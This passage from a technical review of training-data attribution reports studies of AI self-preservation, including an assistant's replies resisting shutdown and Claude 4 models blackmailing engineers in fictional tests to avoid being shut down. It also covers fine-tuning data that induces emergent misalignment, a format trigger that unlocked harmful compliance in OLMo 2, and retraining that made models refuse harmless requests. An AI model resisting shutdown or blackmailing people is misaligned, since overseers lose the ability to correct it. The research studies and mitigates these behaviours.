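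Grosse and colleagues used influence to ask why an early assistant sometimes played the part of a misaligned AI. Besides the shutdown reply, they studied a plan to make paperclips until resources ran out and a reply that gave the assistant's goal as acquiring power and resources. Their argument has four steps:

1. For the largest model, the top texts for the shutdown reply were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing. For the other two replies, they were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI.
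2. No near-copies of the replies turned up, even in data filtered for shared words, where copies would be easiest to find. The model was therefore not simply reciting.
3. If the replies came from planning, with survival or resources as steps towards a goal, texts about complex plans should have ranked high. The researchers saw none.
4. Imitating characters and descriptions from the training data is enough to explain the replies, so there is no need to assume planning.

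The third step is the weakest. As Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, a model could learn to plan from a great many texts, none of which would rank high for any one reply. The concentration figures easily allow for this, since texts outside the top 1% carried between 48% and 88% of positive influence. The score also measures only how a text changes the likelihood of the reply's words, and a story about an AI that fears death makes the words of the shutdown reply more likely whether or not the model chose them by planning. The evidence for abstract imitation is stronger, but Grosse and colleagues call their results weak evidence against planning, which seems right.

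In *Teaching Claude Why*, a later investigation at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion by a different method. They studied why Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*. The researchers considered whether the training meant to shape Claude's behaviour had rewarded such conduct, whether it had spread from other parts of the later training, or whether safety training had left gaps in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible, because safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat without tool use.

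The evidence comes from changing the training and measuring the result, not from searching the training data for influential texts. A scaled-down version of the later training, run on a smaller model, slightly lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour, whereas a faulty reward should have raised it. Training on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate significantly, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Misaligned behaviour was also more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

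Kutasov and colleagues think that the model "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs. The top-ranked texts for the shutdown reply fit this explanation, but the experiments show only that new stories can change the behaviour, not which earlier stories caused it.

### Do the top texts contain what the model learned?

Grosse and colleagues judged relevance mostly by reading the texts. Crowdworkers did the same for seven queries and found most of the top texts relevant. But a text that shares a topic with the query can look relevant even when something else about it produced the score. Later studies defined in advance what a relevant text should contain.

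Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple maths questions on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million training documents against 40 questions of each kind. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions on the smaller model and 30% on the larger one, whose factual questions were more obscure. For the maths questions, they found the answer there only twice on the smaller model and never on the larger one. However, for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found steps of the answer in documents outside the top 500.

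Documents that showed the method often ranked high instead. For questions about the slope of a line, documents giving the procedure in code or mathematics reached the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. In three of the four combinations of model and task, documents also tended to have similar influence on questions that used the same procedure with different numbers. This correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, although the formatting of the steps explained some of it.

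Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models relied on procedural knowledge rather than retrieving answers. They also consider whether the models retrieved answers from rare documents missing from the sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and point out that answers in the sample had little influence.

The slope result is also relevant to the argument about planning. If texts that teach a procedure can rank high when a model carries it out, then the absence of planning texts is some evidence that the model isn't planning. That evidence may be weak, because a textbook can state the slope formula in one line, and few texts teach planning so briefly.

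The passages that state a fact may not be the ones that most raise a model's probability of giving the correct answer. Chang and colleagues took 5,415 factual prompts and searched the whole training set of an 8-billion-parameter model with TrackStar, their compressed influence method, and BM25, a standard text search method. BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 against TrackStar's 0.338. They then trained the finished model for one step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

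Many influential passages contained only part of the fact. For the prompt about Alemayehu Shumye's death in Addis Ababa, the top passage described a professor in California with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other results were noise, such as a gaming podcast that ranked first for the prompt about Cadillac's founding in Detroit. The one-step test measures how a passage affects the finished model and doesn't identify the passages from which the model first learned the fact.

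Sindlinger and colleagues tested relevance more strictly by controlling the training data. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained one GPT-2-type model on the full data and another on the data without the sentences containing that property. They kept only test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For each case, they ranked the training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and on the wrong one, then counted how many of the top ten contained the property.

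| Property | Highest share of the top ten containing it | Best influence method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | K-FAC | worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | K-FAC | about equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | K-FAC | worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | K-FAC | better, at 100% |
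| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | TrackStar | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | TrackStar | worse |

BM25's poor result on facts is partly an artefact of ranking by differences. When the correct and wrong sentences differ only in the name of a country, BM25's ranking depends on little besides those names. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, which fits the earlier finding by Chang and colleagues.

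Facts were also hard to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, and only 261 facts in the Wikipedia model met the test's conditions. With K-FAC, 19% of the top sentences for that model mentioned both of the things a fact connects, and 66% mentioned only one.

These percentages count every sentence without the property as a miss, but many of those sentences were related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested whether such indirect evidence matters for 15 grammatical patterns in five small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and trained again with the same starting parameters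 and data order.

Removing the 60,000 top-ranked sentences for a pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every pattern and every model. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less. The effect was fairly specific, since removing the evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. A ranking with few obvious matches has therefore not necessarily failed. But the experiment supports the ranking only for groups of 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and not for any single sentence near the top of a list.

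### Checks on a ranking

A contrast query helps to separate the behaviour from its topic. Sindlinger and colleagues found that ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well as a contrast query for facts and for two of the grammatical patterns, but not for "himself" or "anymore". For the shutdown reply, an analyst could write a second reply of similar length and style in which the assistant consents, and rank texts by the difference in their influence on the two replies. Stories that merely mention shutting down an AI should then fall in the ranking, leaving stories in which the AI resists near the top.

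Running BM25 on the same candidate texts shows how much word overlap can explain the influence ranking. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the influence scores offer little evidence of abstract generalisation. BM25 is probably also the better tool for finding a passage that states a fact.

Token-level scores can reveal texts that rank high because of one or two words. Grosse and colleagues divided the square root of the summed squares of a text's token scores by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence and 1/√n if n tokens share it equally. They marked texts above 2/3 as spurious, a threshold that equally shared influence exceeds only when it comes from one or two tokens. They don't know whether such texts reflect errors in the method or real influence, so it is better to report how many were removed. Their printed examples also sometimes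 leave out higher-ranked texts. The binary search program they show for a coding query was third after this filter.

The analyst can then test an explanation by editing the text and scoring it again, as in the Astrobia experiment. Variants can include a paraphrase, a version without the passage that seems to matter, a version with only that passage, and one with the order reversed. Each variant needs only one new training gradient. If removing the seemingly important passage barely changes the score, the influence comes from something else in the text.

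## How to combine data attribution with the study of a model's internals

The quantity f in the influence formula has so far been the log-probability of a reply, but it can be anything that varies smoothly with the model's parameters. An analyst who has found an interesting part of the network, such as an attention head or a direction in the activations that tracks a concept, can use a measurement of that part as f and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. The scores then rank training texts by how much an extra copy of each would increase that measurement.

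The analyst has to study the model's internals first, because the measurement must capture what the relevant part of the model does. The ranking of training examples then depends less on the wording of a single reply, which often causes superficial matches.

### Tracing an attention head to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied this idea to induction heads in Pythia, a family of open language models with a published training set and data order. Their score for a training text z is

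score = −∇ₕf ᵀ Ĝₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕL(z)

where the subscript h restricts the calculation to the parameters of one head. Those parameters form four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Chen and colleagues fit EK-FAC to the query and key matrices jointly, because the two act as a product, and to the value and output matrices separately. They then add the three scores.

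An induction head is measured by giving the model random blocks of tokens that repeat. At each position, the measurement f is how much the head's output directly raises the model's preference for the token that followed the current token's previous appearance. A simpler measurement, which checked only whether the head attended to the right place, picked out less effective training texts.

Chen and colleagues scored every sequence from the training window in which the head forms, because scoring the whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute. For the 14-million-parameter model, this window ran from step 1,000 to step 1,999 and contained 1,024,000 sequences. Pythia's published checkpoints are too far apart to show the head forming, so the team retrained the models and saved checkpoints more often.

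They then retrained the models with the same random seeds and data order, either ignoring the gradients of the top-ranked sequences or inserting extra copies. They changed just under 10% of the sequences in the window, or 12% when duplicating data for the 160-million-parameter model. In all four models, from 14 to 160 million parameters, ignoring the top sequences weakened or delayed the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random sequences had almost no effect.

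The top-ranked sequences were highly repetitive and included LaTeX, XML, code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". This fits the function of an induction head, which can only help predict text in which a pattern recurs. Simple repetition does not explain the whole effect, though, because a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and with similar entropy and subject areas, strengthened the heads less.

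Chen and colleagues also had a language model extract templates from the top 2,000 sequences and write programs that use those templates to generate new text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in the four models. In the 160-million-parameter model, templates found with the 14-million-parameter model produced a gain of 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for templates found with the larger model itself. A small model may be enough to find useful data for a larger one.

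In the same runs, in-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues measured it by how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than over the first 50. They regard this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge possible confounders. They changed the training data, not the heads alone, and repetitive text may also train other parts of the network that use context. A stricter test would disable the induction heads in each retrained model and check whether the models still differ in in-context learning.

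### Can the formula describe how a circuit forms?

Grosse and colleagues doubted that influence functions could capture how circuits such as induction heads form. Chen and colleagues' retraining tests only partly resolve that doubt.

They computed influence while the heads were forming, when one more repetitive text could still change them. They did not test influence scores from a finished model.

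The data also changed how fast the heads formed, but not whether they did. Runs with and without the top sequences eventually reached similar induction scores. The score still rose when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the sequences in the window. High-scoring sequences were spread evenly through training, with no cluster before the sudden rise. Sequences from earlier or later stages also worked as replacements. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads form through steady accumulation, which repetitive text speeds up.

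The formula can therefore rank texts by how much they speed up a head that is already forming. It does not explain why the head forms or predict when its score will jump, so the objection from Grosse and colleagues still applies on both points. The objection also applies for anyone who has only a model's final parameters.

The retraining tests covered only induction heads and the simpler heads that attend to the previous token. A circuit that depends on rare data might behave differently. Chen and colleagues also ranked texts for two larger models, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, but did not retrain them.

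### From a concept to a probe score

Many behaviours have no known circuit, but researchers can often find a direction in the activations that tracks them. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation along such a direction as f. For a test prompt x, f = v · a(x), where v is the direction and a(x) is the model's activation vector at some layer. The direction can come from a probe or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features that are often interpretable.

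This choice leads to a much cheaper score in four steps:

1. Let J(x) be the matrix of slopes of the activations with respect to the parameters, and let g be the slope of the training text's loss with respect to its activations. By the chain rule, ∇f = J(x)ᵀv and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg, so the influence score is −vᵀ J(x) (G + λI)⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g.
2. Ignore curvature by replacing the inverse with the identity matrix, which leaves −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g.
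3. Replace J(x) J(z)ᵀ with the identity as well. The score becomes −v · g, and the test prompt drops out. It is high when moving the activations along v would lower the loss on the training text.
4. Estimate −g by the difference between the activations for the training reply and for the model's own reply to the same prompt. The score becomes v · [a(training reply) − a(own reply)].

Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus signs but reach the same final expression, the projection difference. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues had already used it in *Persona Vectors* (2025) to find fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted character trait. A variant called the vector filter takes even less computation because it uses only v · a(training reply). Suppose the activation along an "evil" direction is 3 for both the training reply and the model's own reply. The projection difference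 is 0 because the model already behaves that way, but the vector filter still gives 3.

The two identity matrices and the estimate in step 4 are strong simplifications, so the resulting scores need their own retraining tests. Kowal and colleagues ran such tests on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. They used four datasets, one each of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed maths solutions, and mixed each half and half with benign examples. After fine-tuning on each mixture, they ranked the examples by score, removed those at the top or bottom, trained again and had a language model grade the result.

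Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets, ahead of ordinary influence functions. Training on the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the model trained on the full mixture had an evil score near 1%, while the model trained on the selected subset scored about ten times higher.

Concept Influence was more accurate than influence functions but no faster. For 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence 1,170, while the projection difference took 142 and the vector filter 57. The times for influence functions and Concept Influence exclude fitting the curvature, so the other two methods save even more time than these figures show. These faster methods beat influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions.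 They did much worse on the flawed maths solutions, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

On a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, however, the vector filter did best. Training on all the data raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8.

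*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* deals with behaviours that depend on several features at once. It fits a linear model that predicts refusal from 75 sparse autoencoder features, then estimates how one training step on each example would change the linear model's weights. Retraining without examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. But the linear model is a rough summary of refusal. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it was 69.6% accurate, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

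### Finding the source of an unplanned behaviour

The emergent misalignment tests used data that researchers had deliberately spoiled. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined a fault that arose by itself in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused requests such as "Write a message spreading false information about a competitor". The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected replies. It then still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of samples when the prompt also contained "(no more than 50 words)".

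Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected 150 prompts that showed this change. For each prompt, its researchers subtracted the activations for the old refusal from those for the new, compliant reply, then averaged the differences into one vector. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected reply from those for the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the vector. This method closely resembles the projection difference, but uses the rejected reply in place of the model's own. They also tested the vector causally by adding it to the earlier model's activations, which made that model comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present.

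In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in maths performance. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Twenty language models had written the replies in the dataset. A variant of the probe identified the four worst, and removing all pairs involving them cut the behaviour by 84%.

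When Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than a language-model judge and the gradient method LESS, but both did better than the probe at the smallest number of pairs tested. LESS compares compressed gradients and doesn't use EK-FAC, so we can learn little from this result about influence functions with a good curvature estimate.

Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts, which involved sampling and grading about 3.2 million replies. The probe and LESS both used these prompts, but the judge didn't need them.

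### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting the flagged data

Removing flagged data often does much less than these results suggest. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tested seven behaviours that an OLMo 3 model showed after fine-tuning, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked about 25,000 training examples with EK-FAC, probes, other activation-based scores and a language-model judge. For most behaviours, removing the top 10% had no more effect than removing a random 10%. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the model went on using it.

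Refusal was the main exception. Most of the other behaviours appeared even when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems. They suspect that the model had learned these behaviours before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. If so, no subset of the fine-tuning data is responsible for them, and even a correct ranking could not help.

Their methods worked better on a mixture of 6,000 harmful financial examples and 6,000 benign ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half the data lowered this to 13.9% when the half was chosen at random, 12.2% when EK-FAC chose it, 2.7% when a probe did and 0% when the judge did. A language-model judge is therefore an essential baseline when a reader can recognise the bad examples, but Kowal and colleagues did not include one.

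Other evidence counts against influence scores. According to Kowal and colleagues, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li and colleagues, 2025) found that influence scores can be large even when a model's behaviour barely changes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Li and colleagues for the finding that deleting or upweighting examples chosen by influence often works no better than doing the same to random ones.

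In September 2026, Luo and colleagues reported an experiment testing whether the choice of examples or the type of change was to blame. In four open models, they used EK-FAC to find examples that affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and deleted it, doubled its weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the replies. Deleting and upweighting had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while rewriting had large effects in the intended direction.

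On OLMo 2 7B, the original model declined 47% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting the lowest-scoring examples, which the formula predicted would discourage declining, raised this to 63%, while rewriting random examples raised it to only 50%. Rewriting the lowest-scoring examples also made the model somewhat too cautious, as the share of declined questions that were unanswerable fell from 77% to 68%.

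Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusing harmful requests. The table gives results on two safety benchmarks, where higher means safer.

| Change to the training data | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Double the weight of the highest-scoring examples | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Delete the lowest-scoring examples | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Rewrite the highest-scoring examples as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 |
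| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the highest-scoring examples to comply | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Doubling and deleting should both have made the model safer, but its scores fell slightly. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals did make it safer, but it also halved the model's score on XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones, so the ranking made little difference there.

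Rewriting training texts is a useful way to change a model, but it does not test the influence formula. The formula predicts the effect of giving the original text more or less weight, whereas rewriting replaces the text's gradient with a new one. When rewriting works, it shows that the influence ranking can identify good texts to change, even where the formula's predictions about deletion fail.

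### Choosing between attribution and internal analysis

Attribution alone is enough when the question is about the model's training data. An analyst can check whether a reply copies a source, or whether English texts influence answers in Korean, without knowing which parts of the network are involved.

Internal analysis suits questions about how the model works now. To find out whether refusals depend on a certain direction in the model's activations, an analyst can remove that direction and see whether the refusals stop. A ranking of training texts cannot answer this question, because the same texts could have produced several different mechanisms. Internal analysis is also the only choice when the developer keeps the training data secret.

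Both are needed to find out which data shaped a known part of the network, and they also work well together for behaviours with no fixed wording. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Build a probe for the behaviour and check it causally, as Goodfire did by adding its vector to the activations.
2. Score the whole dataset with the probe, and with a language-model judge if the budget allows.
3. Apply Concept Influence to the top-ranked examples and to a random sample of the rest, because cheap probe scores can miss harmful data that looks unlike the behaviour.
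4. Retrain with the flagged group removed and again with its replies rewritten, and compare each run with the same change to random examples.

To study how a circuit formed, the analyst also needs checkpoints from the period when it was forming. Developers who may want to study this later should save checkpoints often during training.
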